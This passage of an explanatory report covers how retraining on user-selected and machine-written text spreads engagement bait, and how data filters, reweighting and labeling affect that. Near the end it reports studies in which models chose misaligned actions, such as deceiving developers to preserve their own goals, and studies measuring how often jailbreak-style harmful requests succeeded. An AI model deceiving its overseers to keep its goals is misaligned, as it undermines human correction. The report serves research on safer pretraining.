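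An RLHF developer chooses β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and can stop training when the model has moved far enough. When models are repeatedly trained on outputs that users selected, β falls with every round without anyone deciding that it should. RLHF raters also answer a question that the developer wrote, while users in this loop can pick an output for any reason. The human preferences that Ferbach and colleagues say the loop optimizes are therefore the ones that users' choices reveal, which can include a preference for bait.

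Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × (variance of e^r) / (highest possible e^r)

The average can stop rising only when the variance is zero, so the model ends up producing only outputs with the highest reward. The variance can rise first, though. In the bait example with very large K, it rises from 0.09 to 0.25 by the third round, when bait and other text are about equally common, and drops below 0.01 by the tenth. A developer who checked the variety of the output after two or three rounds could easily think it was improving.

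The remaining outputs can still vary. If users like celebrity gossip and health scares equally, and more than anything else, the ratio between the two stays the same. The model stops producing everything else, even outputs that users like only slightly less.

Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on pictures of ten kinds of objects and animals, using an image classifier in place of a user. When the classifier favored airplanes, the generator eventually produced almost nothing else. They then changed the reward to the classifier's confidence in its answer, whatever the answer was. This reward didn't explicitly favor any kind of image, but the classifier recognizes some kinds more easily than others, and the proportions of each kind in the generator's output became increasingly unequal. Readers who voted only for clear writing might similarly shift a model toward subjects that are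 easy to explain.

### Adding reference data

Ferbach and colleagues also consider adding reference data, such as human-written text, in every round instead of training only on outputs that users picked. A model that represents the original data well can then stay close to it without user selection, even if a large share of its training text is synthetic. If users select outputs and like some more than others, the model will move away from the original data, but reference data can limit how far.

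For the bait example, let s be the share of picks in each round's training text and a the share of bait in the reference data. With very large K, a model whose output is a share b bait leads to a next model with a share of

(1 − s) × a + s × 2b / (1 + b)

The process settles when this equals b. If half of each round's data is reference data with 10% bait, the share of bait settles at 25%. If writers have already adapted to the ranking and the reference data contain 20% bait, it settles at 37%. The table gives the same calculation for other mixtures.

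| Share of picks in the training text | Reference data with 10% bait | Reference data with 20% bait |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 22% |
| 35% | 16% | 29% |
| 50% | 25% | 37% |
| 90% | 82% | 84% |

Estimates of the machine-written share of the web range from 10% to 50%, the range covered by the top three rows. At 10%, selection adds only one or two percentage points to the share of bait, so a change in what people write matters much more than the loop. At 90%, the loop matters far more than the quality of the reference data. The top rows may also overstate the effect, because they count all machine-written text as popular, and many machine-written articles seem to have hardly any readers.

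The same process can reduce bait if readers dislike it. If they choose other text twice as readily as bait, and half of each round's training data is reference data with 10% bait, the share of bait settles at about 7%.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the model can move from the reference data, but it applies only when user-selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data, where K is the number of options per choice. With four options, the share must be below 25%. In their image experiment, where the share was a third, the ten kinds of image stayed about equally common, and the average reward rose, then leveled off.

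### When tastes follow the model

Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' tastes stay the same, but people may come to like what they often see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by moving users' tastes a little toward the model's average output after each round.

If models train only on outputs that users have selected, the process can settle into a state where the model produces a single type of output and users' tastes have shifted to match it. Any type can become the only one if it starts with a large enough share of the output and users' tastes start close enough to it, so the outcome depends on the starting point. The proof requires that starting share to be more than three-quarters.

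The experiments show lock-in from a much lower starting point. Wei and colleagues paired an image generator whose output was about 10% airplanes with simulated users who liked only airplanes. After 20 rounds, the share of airplanes exceeded 95%. When the simulated users liked only cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. News articles generated by GPT-2 went from a mixture of four subjects to over 90% sports in ten rounds.

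These results provide little evidence about the effects of drifting tastes, because the simulated users began with extreme tastes that moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round. Fixed tastes would have led to the same outcome. When Wei and colleagues raised the rate to 30%, lock-in took longer, because users first moved toward the model's output while it was still varied.

Enough reference data removes the dependence on the starting point. Wei and colleagues prove that the process then has one stable outcome, which it reaches whatever the first model and the users' initial tastes were. The proof applies when

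s × (L₁ + 2L₂) < 1

Here s is again the share of picks, L₁ = 2e^(2τ) × (2 + e^(2τ)), and L₂ = 2τ × e^(4τ). τ measures how sharply users distinguish between outputs. Rewards run from −1 to 1, so users can be up to e^(2τ) times as likely to choose the best-liked output as the least-liked one. The condition allows only a very small share of picks.

| τ | Largest possible preference | Share of picks must stay below |
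|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 to 1 | 17% |
| 0.35 | 2 to 1 | 4.6% |
| 1 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.28% |
| 5 | 22,000 to 1 | about 1 in 10 billion |

The second row matches the 2-to-1 preference in the bait example, and the last row uses the value from Wei and colleagues' main experiments. Picks made up 10% of the training text in those experiments, about a billion times the guaranteed limit. The process still reached similar, nearly even mixtures from different starting points. With 50% picks, airplanes leveled off at about half of the output instead of taking over.

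The condition is therefore much stricter than necessary, as Wei and colleagues recognize. A developer can learn almost nothing from it about how much user-selected text is safe in practice. A single stable outcome also isn't necessarily good. In the bait example with half reference data, every starting point leads to 25% bait, which is two and a half times the share in the reference data.

### Tweets, forum posts and encyclopedia text

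The effect of repeated training may also depend on the kind of text. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, using two collections of tweets, two of Reddit posts and one of Wikipedia paragraphs. They fine-tuned a model on 8,000 human texts, had it write new ones, and added these to a growing pool along with fresh human texts. They then trained a new model on 4,000 texts from the pool. They repeated this for 20 generations, choosing the model each time from four with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. Nobody selected the outputs, so any changes came from repeated training alone.

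For one of the tweet collections, quality and variety barely changed when machine-written texts made up a sixteenth of the additions. Both fell at an eighth and fell further at a quarter. Raising the share beyond half made little further difference. Quality and variety also fell for one of the Reddit collections, but only slightly for the other. For Wikipedia, the largest drops came at intermediate shares of machine-written text. Kovač and colleagues suspect this happens because the models' own biases interact with the human text.

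To find out which text properties mattered, they divided four of the collections into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each group. Another language model judged quality, and an embedding model measured variety in meaning. The table shows the overall associations. "Single cluster" means that the texts' embeddings group around one center.

| Property of the human text | Loss of variety in meaning | Loss of quality |
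|---|---|---|
| Varied vocabulary | Larger | Larger |
| Single cluster | Larger | Larger |
| Greater length | No clear link | Larger |
| Varied meanings | No clear link | Smaller |
| Positive tone | No clear link | Smaller |
| High quality | Smaller | Smaller |

Varied vocabulary was the most consistent predictor of damage. Perhaps varied wording is harder for a small model to learn from a few thousand texts, so more of it is lost in each generation. Based on these results, threads that express the same few ideas in many different ways would be especially vulnerable, and careful writing on many subjects would be less so. However, the properties Kovač and colleagues studied didn't include likes or other engagement, so their results don't show whether popular posts fare worse than unpopular ones.

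Kovač and colleagues then trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs together. They tested whether the properties of each kind of human text predicted changes in each kind of text the models wrote. Of 21 statistically significant links, only three were between different kinds of text. Chance alone would make about 5% of the 72 possible links between different kinds, or three to four, look significant. The experiment therefore provides no real evidence that poor tweets affect how a model writes an encyclopedia article.

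The likely reason is that the models learned to keep the three kinds of text apart, as Kovač and colleagues had hypothesized. The instructions made this easier because they specified which kind of text to write. A chatbot user who asks a plain question doesn't name a platform, and the experiment doesn't show which style the model would then use. The researchers also didn't test reasoning, which got worse in the brain-rot experiment after models were trained on short, popular tweets.

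A final test used tweets by US senators. Over the generations, neutral tweets replaced strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing ones. Collections that leaned moderately left produced output further to the left, and those that leaned moderately right also produced left-leaning output. Repeated training alone therefore doesn't necessarily make political text more extreme. User selection could make it more extreme if engagement ranking favors angry political posts, but no experiment has combined repeated training with selection by real readers.

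### Filters, other models and new writing

In the models of user selection, every pick goes straight into training, but developers usually filter their data first. In the bait example, a filter that passed bait at half the rate of other text would cancel readers' 2-to-1 preference and keep bait at 10%. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) cites a proof that checking synthetic data can mitigate collapse if the checks are effective enough. But a filter trained on readers' votes could also favor bait and make the selection stronger.

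These models also describe a single developer whose model learns from its own output, while the web contains text from many models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that differences between models help to preserve variety. The benefit may be limited in practice, because Jiang and colleagues found that different models give similar answers. Wei and colleagues describe research in which models learned from one another's output and the effect of well-meant user selection could grow, shrink or reverse. In other research they cite, users who deliberately picked bad outputs steered the model away from what genuine users wanted.

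These mathematical models keep the reference data the same from round to round, so they leave out the benefit of new human writing, which brings in events, words and ideas that no earlier language model could have produced. They also leave out the possibility that human writing gets worse, as it would if writers behaved like those in the creator game. They treat the reference data as unselected, although readers' likes also influence which human posts spread. If the same 2-to-1 preference applied to the human half of the training text, that half would contain 18% bait instead of 10%, and the language model's output would settle at 35% bait instead of 25%.

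Readers can also get tired of a style, as Upworthy's readers may have. If bait loses its advantage once it makes up 30% of what people see, selection won't raise its share beyond that.

The selection weight is the most important missing number. The bait example assumes a weight of 2, and the simulated users in the experiments by Wei and colleagues had far stronger preferences. In Upworthy's trials, one more negative word raised a headline's click rate by only 2.3%, which corresponds to a weight of 1.023. At that weight, with very large K and no reference data, a style that started at 10% would reach 11% after five rounds and would need almost 100 rounds to reach 50%.

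## Filtering and sourcing data to limit the effect

A filter that removed enough bait could offset readers' preference for it. But the best-documented filters score pages for educational value or for resemblance to examples of good text, so they reduce bait only if it happens to score badly.

### Filters for educational value

FineWeb-Edu is a prominent example of a filtered dataset. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made it from its larger corpus, FineWeb. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *The FineWeb Datasets*. Having a large language model rate every page would have cost too much, so they had Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct rate a sample of 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. They told it to focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge so that it wouldn't favor highly technical papers.

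They then trained a much cheaper classifier to imitate these ratings. From a page's embedding, the list of numbers x, the classifier computes

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Training adjusts b and the weights w to bring the scores close to Llama's ratings. Keeping only pages with a rounded score of at least 3 left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb.

Penedo and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from either FineWeb or FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU's exam questions, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, a set of grade-school science questions, the FineWeb-Edu model scored 57% and the FineWeb model 46%.

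Hugging Face's *FineWeb*, a blog post about the same project, reports that a stricter filter, with a threshold above 3, raised scores on knowledge and reasoning tests but significantly lowered them on HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense about everyday situations and physical objects. Pages that teach schoolchildren may contain little practical knowledge, such as how to remove a stain from a shirt.

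The filter also changed the mix of subjects, increasing the share of education, history and politics and reducing that of business, entertainment and travel. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu was better at predicting Wikipedia and academic papers, but worse at predicting Reddit posts and tweets in African American English.

If celebrity news contains more bait than history does, this filter reduces bait partly by removing celebrity news. It would then also remove a careful film review, and it could keep a lurid but informative page about the Borgias. Penedo and colleagues didn't measure bait, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

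### What the score measures

Developers often assume that a filter trained on good examples works by finding pages that resemble them. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (originally *The Data-Quality Illusion*), show that this is only half right. A perfect classifier, trained on equal numbers of good examples and ordinary web pages, would give a page of type x the score

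(share of x among the good examples) / (share of x among the good examples + share of x on the web)

The filter favors content that makes up a larger share of the good examples than of the web. Suppose recipes make up 4% of the examples and 8% of the web, while solved math problems make up 1% of the examples and 0.1% of the web. Recipes score 0.33 and math problems score 0.91, so the filter keeps the math problems first, although recipes are four times as common among the examples.

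The filter reduces bait only if the good examples contain less of it than the web does. If bait makes up 20% of both, it scores 0.5 and the filter doesn't reduce it. Respected newspapers have also moved toward the style of Upworthy's headlines, so a developer who uses recent news articles as good examples may include some of the wording the filter is supposed to remove.

Nait Saada and colleagues trained 350-million-parameter models on increasingly strict selections of web pages. Test scores generally rose, but the models often got worse at predicting the good examples used to guide the selection. In another experiment, they built a set of good examples large enough to train on directly. A model trained on that set scored 50.1% on ARC-Easy, while a model trained on web pages selected using the set scored 53.8%.

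They conclude that these filters help mainly by removing bad pages. Small collections of excellent text, which lack variety, are therefore more useful for training a filter than a model.

The score also seems to reflect style and subject more than general quality. Nait Saada and colleagues reasoned that if one text collection is really better than another, training on it should improve predictions even for the worse one. This mostly held when they made text worse by shuffling its words, but not when they compared pages with high and low filter scores.

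Some individual scores are plainly wrong. In *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the DataComp-LM filter, which was trained on forum explanations and chatbot-style answers. The rebuilt filter gave a well-written list of companies' donations during the Covid-19 pandemic a 0% chance of being good text, and some meaningless script a 100% chance. News is common on the web but rare among the filter's examples, so the formula predicts a low score for it. Seo and colleagues picked these as extreme cases, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

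Seo and colleagues propose a simpler filter based only on how common a document's words are. Normal prose mixes very common words such as "the" with rarer ones in fairly stable proportions, so the filter drops documents that are far from typical. The filter selected 3 billion tokens in 15 minutes and gave better average test scores than a method that needed 216 hours on graphics processors. It can catch gibberish, but it will pass clickbait headlines because they are normal sentences with normal words.

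### Rewording a page to get it through

A filter that responds to style can let in poor content written in the right style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) tested this in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* by having a language model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia while preserving their information. They then scored both versions of each page with three educational filters.

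Rewriting the pages raised their average FineWeb-Edu score from 1.19 to 1.49 and their scores on the other two filters by about 0.4. With a threshold of 3, 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted, depending on the filter. That is a large change for FineWeb-Edu's filter, which normally keeps less than a tenth of the text. The rewritten versions scored higher in all 26 subject areas tested.

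A better layout can make a page more educational, so some of the increase may be deserved. To check the Llama ratings that such filters learn from, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz had students rate 100 pages using the same instructions. The students' ratings were 0.77 points lower than Llama's on average. However, the pages were drawn from those whose filter scores had changed most after rewriting, so the difference may be smaller for ordinary pages.

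Filters that favor an orderly, impersonal style may also favor machine-written text, since chatbots tend to write that way. The DataComp-LM filter was also trained partly on machine-written answers. If such filters pass machine-written pages at a higher rate than human-written ones, the filtered data will contain a larger share of machine-written text than the raw crawl. None of these studies tested whether this happens.

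### Whose writing passes

Style also depends on who is writing. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter and applied it to 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers, which they could match with data about each school's area.

Articles from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher. Each effect was modest with the others held fixed. A doubling of local home values added about one percentage point to the average score, as did a 17-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree.

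The effects add up, though. One school might have 2,000 students and be in a fully urban county where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000. Another might have 250 students and be in a fully rural county where 15% have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000. By the study's estimates, the first school's newspaper would score about 14 points higher. These factors and a few others explained only 14% of the variation in scores between schools, so many rural papers still outscored urban ones.

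Subject affected the score far more than pronouns or length did. Among opinion pieces, articles about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than articles about food. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9. The filter therefore penalizes some features of Upworthy's style, such as pronouns, but it favors politics, which also gets more engagement than other subjects on X.

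Gururangan and colleagues found no significant difference between the filter's scores for articles from news sites rated high for factual accuracy and those from sites rated low. A developer therefore can't expect such a filter to distinguish an accurate article from a false one with the same vocabulary. The filter also scored Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays lower than prize-winning nonfiction and novels.

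### Reweighting the web by subject and format

A developer can set the mix of subjects directly instead of letting a filter change it by accident. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned crawl into 24 topics and 24 formats, such as tutorials, academic writing and question-and-answer forums. To find a good mix, they trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and fitted a statistical model that predicts test performance from the proportions. They then trained billion-parameter models on the predicted best mixture and compared average scores on nine tests.

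| Quality filter | Original mix of subjects and formats | Reweighted mix |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6% | 54.6% |
| FineWeb-Edu | 54.2% | 56.2% |
| DataComp-LM | 55.1% | 56.1% |

Reweighting alone did slightly better than the FineWeb-Edu filter alone. Wettig and colleagues also copied the filter's mix of subjects and formats using pages it hadn't chosen individually, and this kept up to 84% of the filter's gain. Most of that gain may therefore come from favoring certain subjects and formats rather than from picking the better pages within them. The same approach kept much less of the DataComp-LM filter's gain.

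Wettig and colleagues combine the two in a way that could help against bait. They first decide how much text to take from each category, then use the filter to pick the best pages within it. Suppose a filter would normally keep 20% of history pages and 2% of entertainment pages. If the developer instead keeps the top 10% of each, entertainment pages are ranked only against one another, so the film review is more likely to stay while the worst gossip is still removed. This works only if the filter ranks the review above the gossip.

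The mixtures also depend on the two tests Wettig and colleagues tuned them to. Tuning for MMLU favored more science, history and health, while tuning for HellaSwag favored more pages about hobbies, fashion and beauty. Tuning for how well a model comforts the bereaved would presumably produce a different mixture.

### Selecting for variety

Ma and colleagues avoid choosing subjects at all. Their method, leverage-score sampling, picks texts unlike those already selected. It finds the main directions in which the selected texts' embeddings vary. A new text's score is

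Σ zᵢ² / (σᵢ² + λ)

Here zᵢ is how far the new text points in direction i, σᵢ² is how much the selected texts already point that way, and λ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Suppose 90% of the selected texts are about sports and 10% about poetry, and the two subjects point in unrelated directions. A new sports text then scores about 1.1, and a new poem scores 10.

The models have 1.1 billion parameters and were trained on different selections from a crawl. The code column gives the number of bits needed per byte of computer code, so lower is better.

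| Web text used | Average on seven language tests | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 47.7% | 2.73 |
| Most varied 40% | 48.9% | 2.56 |
| Top 40% by the DataComp-LM filter | 50.2% | 2.67 |

The quality filter was still better for language tests, and the varied selection was better for code. Adding a separate collection of programs to both made the difference in code much smaller but did not eliminate it.

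Selecting for variety would counteract homogenization, since another phone case description adds almost nothing new to a dataset that already has thousands. Whether it would reduce engagement bait is less clear. Unusual spam can score as high on variety as a poem, and two articles on the same subject may get similar scores even if only one has a clickbait headline.

Variety may also matter less than one would expect. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of German language models, found that several passes over a small, strictly filtered set of texts consistently worked better than one pass over a larger, less filtered set. Its filters looked for coherence, factual density and clear teaching. A developer working in a language with limited text can therefore filter strictly and still have enough training data by repeating what remains, but that data will be less varied.

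### Screening by engagement

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* suggests that developers use engagement data to screen text for continual pretraining, taking particular care with short posts that are very popular but not very informative. A platform that trains a model on its own posts could do this easily because it has the engagement counts.

A developer who starts from a web crawl usually can't filter pages by how much engagement they received. Common Crawl's raw files contain each page's code and some technical details of the request, as Penedo and colleagues explain, but no separate record of how readers reacted. A social media page's code may include a like count from the day of the crawl, but text extraction tends to remove it. A copy of the post on another site may never have had the count, and most ordinary web pages have no public count.

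Even if a developer had the popularity counts, popularity alone would be a poor filter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of all posts are bait, compared with 15% of the most popular 3%. Deleting that 3% would only lower the share of bait from 10% to 9.8%. It would also remove the best jokes and the most useful explanations. Li and colleagues, by contrast, used high-scoring forum answers as examples of what to keep. It would make more sense to combine popularity with length and content, or to treat popular posts differently depending on the site.

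Crawls also show whether a text lasted, which is another sign that somebody valued it. Penedo and colleagues removed from older crawls every page that had a near-copy in a newer one. This left only about 10% of the text in a crawl from 2013. A model trained on the remaining text did worse than one trained on the removed text, and the remaining text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords. Text that stayed online or spread to other sites was evidently better training data, at least as measured by the tests. A page can also last because nobody deleted it, so this is only a rough signal.

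### Detecting machine-written text

A developer can try to delete machine-written pages to weaken the recursive effect. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pages are machine-written, and a detector misses 2% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the human-written pages. It flags 98 machine-written pages and 9 human-written ones. After the developer deletes the flagged pages, only 2 of the remaining 893 are machine-written.

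Those error rates are close to Graphite's results for untouched model output. If people have edited many of the machine-written pages and the detector misses 40% of them, 40 of the 931 remaining pages are machine-written. That is about 4%, still less than half the original share. But deleting the detected pages doesn't remove the engagement bait in pages written by people.

The company that runs a model can watermark its output to make it easier to recognize. At each step, the program slightly boosts the probability of a secretly chosen half of the vocabulary. Someone with the key can then count how many words come from the boosted halves. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 would, with a standard deviation of 7. If the watermark raises the count to 120, that is nearly three standard deviations above the average. In a 25-word post, the same watermark would produce about 15 instead of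 12.5, a difference of only one standard deviation, which could easily be chance.

Watermarks work poorly on short posts, which are common in feeds. Rewording can also weaken them, and anyone who runs an open model can leave them out. Signed labels attached to a file are more precise, but they disappear when someone copies and pastes the text elsewhere.

### Using older archives and checking newer ones

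A developer can avoid having to detect text written by language models by using crawls from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which contain little of it. These archives are free and could supply a fixed stock of reference data. But a model trained only on them would have no information about later events, products or slang.

Old archives also don't solve the incentive problem, because a corpus from 2021 is nearly free of chatbots' influence but still full of text that people wrote for clicks.

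It is also uncertain how much worse newer crawls are. Hugging Face trained 192 models of 1.8 billion parameters each, two for each of 96 crawls, and compared their test scores. Some crawls produced much worse models than others, and Hugging Face couldn't identify why. Models trained on the most recent crawls scored well.

To see whether these contained more machine-written text, Hugging Face counted phrases that ChatGPT often uses, such as "delve" and "rich tapestry". Their frequency was roughly constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. Hugging Face concluded that the additional machine-written text didn't seem to do drastic harm and might even have helped. It cautioned that this may not hold for much larger training runs.

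This is reassuring about test scores but not about variety, because the tests have fixed correct answers. A model could do well on them while losing rare subjects or always comparing time to a river. The crawls also ended in 2024, so machine-written text had less time to accumulate. And these were single rounds of training, so they don't rule out the decline Minchev and colleagues found over repeated rounds.

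### Labeling poor text instead of deleting it

A model that never sees bait can't learn to recognize it. Labeling offers a way to keep bait in the corpus without teaching the model to write it by default. Suppose "everything" follows "This changes" 60% of the time in bait and 5% of the time in other text. If a fifth of the examples are bait, a model trained without labels learns a probability of

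0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 5% = 16%

If each text starts with a marker for "bait" or "good", the model can learn the two probabilities separately. The developer then puts the "good" marker before every request, and the probability falls to 5%.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues tested conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023). They automatically scored pieces of training text for undesirable features, such as toxic language and personal information, and marked each piece as good or bad. Models trained this way produced up to ten times less undesirable text than normally pretrained models and did about as well on other tasks. The method also worked better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning to correct the model.

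Kovač and colleagues' experiment, in which models kept tweets and encyclopedia text apart, supports the same conclusion. But both studies used small models, and neither tested bait. A developer also has to detect bait before labeling it. If the labels were only as reliable as GPT-4o-mini's in the brain-rot experiment, some bait would carry the "good" marker and the model would learn to write it.

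*When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) describes models with a billion parameters trained on web pages deliberately mixed with posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Adding some 4chan text gave the models a more distinct internal representation of toxicity, but they also wrote more toxic text. When the researchers then adjusted the models' internal activity to suppress toxicity, the models balanced low toxicity and general ability better than models trained on clean text alone.

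The same might be true of bait if a model represents it as one distinct feature, but it may not. A headline that withholds the news has recognizable wording, whereas a well-written article on an enraging but trivial subject could be bait only because of what it leaves out.

### Rewriting

Developers can also have a language model rewrite poor pages. This is well suited to clickbait whose headline withholds a fact that the article contains, because the model can put the fact in the headline. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz note that developers have already rewritten web text in Wikipedia's style to improve it, but only after filtering out the worst pages.

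The developers' own experiment shows that rewriting text before filtering it can strip the capital letters and exclamation marks from a false claim about vaccines, which then passes as educational. The rewritten version could be worse training data than the original, because the model would no longer learn to associate the claim with an unreliable style.

Rewriting also turns human text into machine-written text. If one model rewrites a billion pages, the phrases and sentence patterns it uses most will recur across them, much as Change.org's drafting tool made petitions more alike. A developer can limit this by rewriting only the headline, or by keeping the original alongside the rewrite and labeling both.

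### Licensed, public-domain and commissioned text

Developers can also rely less on the open web. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) describes a corpus of permissively licensed text made mainly for Dutch models. Its developers prefer curated and moderated collections to Reddit and Common Crawl, which they consider likely to contain discriminatory, offensive or outdated opinions unless thoroughly filtered. They also created some new data. Moderation removes abuse more reliably than bait, but writers have less reason to produce bait for collections that nobody ranks by engagement.

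The main difficulty is that alternatives to crawled web pages supply little text. Seo and colleagues report that one version of the open corpus Dolma is 0.2% free books from Project Gutenberg, 0.1% Wikipedia and Wikibooks, and about three quarters Common Crawl. A developer can train on the books several times, but that doesn't add new subjects.

Public-domain books are old because copyright lasts for decades. A model trained mostly on them would reflect the knowledge and opinions of the periods in which they were written. Licensed newspapers are more current, but some of their text was also written to attract clicks, and paying for a license doesn't change that text.

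Commissioned writing gives the developer the most control, because the developer can ask for clear explanations and the writers have no feed to reward them for being sensational. But at an assumed ten cents a word, a billion words would cost $100 million and amount to less than 0.1% of DCLM-Baseline. Some writers would probably also use chatbots, which Schaeffer and colleagues suspected had happened when they tried to collect human answers.

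Small amounts of such text are better used as examples for a quality filter, which then selects similar pages from the whole web, or as example answers in post-training. In a filter, a few thousand well-chosen pages could affect trillions of tokens, so choosing them deserves much more attention than their number suggests.

### Removing bait without removing people

A filter strict enough to remove most bait will also remove text that is merely unusual. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text to an English corpus at a ratio of 1 to 100, their word-frequency filter classified nearly all of it as noise. At a ratio of 20 to 100, the filter rejected Chinese text about as often as random selection would, although the articles were equally well written in both cases. A small model might learn nothing from so few Chinese articles, but this kind of filter can exclude a community's writing just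 because there is little of it online.

Filters for offensive language can also flag text about some groups more often than text about others. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, tested four such filters on sentences from Common Crawl that mention people's gender or regional origin. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a list of sexual words flagged 77% of those mentioning transgender people, compared with 49% of those mentioning people who are not transgender. The difference depended on the filter, and a list of slurs flagged sentences mentioning transgender people slightly less often.

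Two linguistics students judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that filters flagged. One of these describes how audiences in the early 1970s reacted to a Black woman who sang about sex. The sample deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the percentage would probably be lower for flagged text in general.

Word lists do more damage when developers apply them to whole pages. C4's filter drops any page that contains a single listed word. If each sentence has an independent 1% chance of containing one, a page with 100 sentences has a 63% chance of being dropped. The filter would therefore drop long interviews and memoirs more often than short advertisements.

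Average test scores can hide such losses. Suppose a filter removes 80% of bait and 10% of other text, so that bait falls from 20% of the corpus to about 5%. Suppose it also removes half of the text by a group that writes 1% of the web. The group's share falls by about a third, to 0.66%, and scores on a school science test would probably not change noticeably. If later models train on this model's output, the group's subjects and expressions come even closer to disappearing.

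Applying the filter separately to each group's writing would avoid some of this, as it does for subjects. But the developer would have to know who wrote each page, and Gururangan and colleagues warn that tracking authors' demographic details on a large scale would be invasive. Sorting text by dialect, region or type of site is easier and requires no information about individuals, but these categories match groups of people only roughly.

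A developer can also check what a filter throws away. Stranisci and colleagues asked annotators what harm could follow from keeping each text and from removing it. For a bait filter, readers could answer the same two questions about a sample of rejected pages, with extra pages from communities whose pages the filter rejects unusually often. They would have to read each page to the end, because a headline alone doesn't show whether the article was worth opening.

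## Getting considered values into training by other signals

Asking readers about rejected pages would bring their judgment into a filter. It wouldn't settle what the filtered corpus should look like, because a corpus can represent human values in several ways, and these can conflict.

### Three meanings of "representative"

A corpus could represent each view in proportion to the number of people who hold it. It could represent published text, as an unfiltered crawl roughly does. Or it could represent the judgments people reach after reflection.

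Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars, and 40% of residents are in favor. The opponents are angrier and write nine-tenths of the posts about it, so only 10% of the text is in favor. If the residents spent two evenings with the traffic data and with visitors from towns that had tried it, 55% would be in favor. (All these figures are invented.)

Ordinary pretraining pushes a model toward the 10%, because the −log p measure rewards it for matching the proportions in its text. Filters tend to drop some groups' writing, and correcting for that could bring the corpus closer to 40%. A developer could also reweight the posts to reach 55%, but couldn't learn that figure from the posts, because the two evenings never took place.

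A chatbot doesn't have to side with any of these majorities, because it can explain both sides. Considered values matter more for habits that affect every answer, such as whether to state a fact plainly or hold it back for effect.

### Do attitudes in pretraining text last?

If post-training replaced the attitudes a model picked up earlier, what the corpus represents would matter much less. Researchers have tested whether this happens mainly by using text about AI systems, not engagement bait.

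Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens each. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% machine-written documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations, with the systems behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's. The models then answered questions that offered an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as deceiving developers to preserve the model's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

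| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

For each question in the middle column, the added text included about 2,800 documents describing a similar situation, which comes close to teaching the answers. But the good examples worked about as well on questions without such documents.

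All four models then went through the same post-training. When also instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The added documents lowered average scores on ability tests by 2 to 4 points. Most of the benefit remained when Tice and colleagues added the documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, so a developer could try this on an existing model.

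However, attitudes don't simply carry over. After post-training, the model that had seen bad examples chose misaligned actions less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that behavior may be easier to target in post-training if the model has already seen it.

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) tested several ways of handling harmful web text, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. After safety tuning, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. The researchers then trained them briefly on math problems, which revealed differences between the models that the safety tuning had hidden.

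| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest pages | 43.8% |
| Safest pages and rewritten unsafe ones | 33.6% |
| The same, plus examples of refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

The full method, which also tags harmful passages, lowered the rate to 8.4%. Deleting everything unsafe made the model less safe than leaving the web data unchanged, perhaps because the model had never learned to recognize a harmful request. In a medical test setting, *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) likewise found that neither filtering nor rewriting was enough. Attacks that fine-tuned the model succeeded 43% of the time after filtering and 62% after rewriting, but only 2% after training that included regular reflections on safety.

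If the same holds for engagement bait, a developer should both remove headlines that withhold the news and add text explaining why such headlines cheat readers. None of these experiments tested that.

### The case that post-training dominates

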